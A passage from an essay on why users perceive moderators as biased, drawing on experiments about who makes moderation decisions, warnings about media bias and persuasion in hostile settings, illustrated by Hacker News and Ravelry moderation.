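Participants then answered five questions about each decision-maker, such as whether it could be trusted and whether Facebook should keep using it. The scores had a range of 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. Their lead of 1.0 over contractors could easily be due to chance.

Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered far more than who made it. The score was about 7.4 points higher among those who agreed most than among those who disagreed most, four times the largest gap between decision-makers. Disagreement lowered the score by about the same amount whoever had supposedly decided, so an expert panel didn't noticeably soften the disappointment.

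One of the five questions asked how satisfied participants were with how the particular decision was handled, which is close to asking whether they agreed with it. But separate analyses of the other questions gave consistent results. Many participants explained their ratings only by their opinion of the post and the decision, and some judged a whole process by the one example they had seen. They were drawing conclusions about contractors or juries from a decision that was actually random. Forum users may do much the same with a single removal.

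At the end, participants compared the four directly:

| Decision-maker | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Some columns add up to more than 100 per cent because participants could name more than one. About half thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but roughly a third trusted it least, often because they thought it could not understand context. Similarly, a moderator could convince users that the rules apply equally to everyone without convincing them that the decisions are good. Participants rated juries poorly on impartiality mainly because they expected jurors to follow their own opinions, so review by users might not reassure a suspicious minority even if the reviewers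 were fair.

Pan and colleagues studied bystanders, and people who have lost a post of their own probably care even more about the outcome. But the researchers deliberately picked divisive posts. Who makes the decision might matter more, relative to the outcome, for posts most people agree on.

### Does it help to warn people?

Telling people that partisans tend to see bias against themselves might also correct a mistaken suspicion. The closest evidence comes from broader lessons about the news, and it is not encouraging. Vraga and Tully (2015), in *Media Literacy Messages and Hostile Media Perceptions*, showed people a short public service announcement about media literacy before a political programme. It made no difference to liberals' opinions of the programme. Conservatives who saw it thought better of a neutral or conservative host, but even worse of a liberal one. A similar message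 might therefore make conservatives less suspicious of a moderator they saw as neutral, but more suspicious of one they took for a liberal.

*How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* (2022) found that warning people about media bias can also make them see more of it. Its 985 participants read a slanted liberal or conservative article, some of them after a warning message. Since the articles really were slanted, seeing more bias may have been an improvement. But the warning could also lead people to see bias in a balanced article, which the experiment did not test.

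### Can argument change anyone's mind?

Dang thinks the skew comes from human nature and the design of Hacker News, so it will not change and argument cannot affect it. He thinks only splitting the site into separate groups could make a difference, and he would be scared to change something so basic.

The experiments partly support him. The facts in Lilley and Wheaton's survey hardly changed the views of people who had made no commitment, and in Pan and colleagues' experiment people judged the process mostly by whether they liked its decisions. Even reminding people of an identity they share with their opponents reduces the disagreement only slightly.

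But the argument may work in less hostile settings. Kim's *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports two survey experiments in which both welcome and unwelcome information persuaded partisans under ordinary conditions. Partisans who were randomly made to feel adversarial dismissed more of the unwelcome information, and the two sides ended up further apart after considering the same facts. Dang usually makes his case to someone who has just accused him of bias, often under a moderator's warning and in front of an audience. That is about the worst setting for persuasion, so his failures there don't show that the argument would fail everywhere.

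He may also underestimate his successes, because people he persuades have no reason to keep writing to him. James Fisher gave up his conspiracy theory about the flat-earth essay once the moderators explained what had happened to it, and the AI enthusiast johnfn accepted part of dang's account. The moderators gave Fisher facts about his post, which are easier to accept than a theory about one's own psychology. Two cases can't show how often either kind of reply works.

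A moderator can also use the theory to dismiss a valid complaint. When potsandpans called the moderation biased, dang replied with links about the clustering illusion and people's tendency to overlook counterexamples. Potsandpans found it curious that "merely pointing out that you unevenly moderate" had prompted another such link. The objection is fair, since dang's reply also conceded that the moderation was uneven.

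If partisans complain whether or not moderators are biased, showing that someone is a partisan doesn't refute their complaint. A Ravelry moderator who answered conservatives with a link to the hostile media effect would have described a real tendency but ignored a real difference in how often their posts were moderated. Moderators have loyalties too, and Shen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who are confident of their own impartiality may make more biased decisions. A moderator who attributes every accusation to the accuser's psychology has little reason to doubt their own impartiality.

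Many complaints are narrower than a charge of bias. One Ravelry user asked, "Could you please clarify why my post was modded?" A moderator can answer by naming the rule and the words that broke it, and by looking at any similar post the user says went unpunished.
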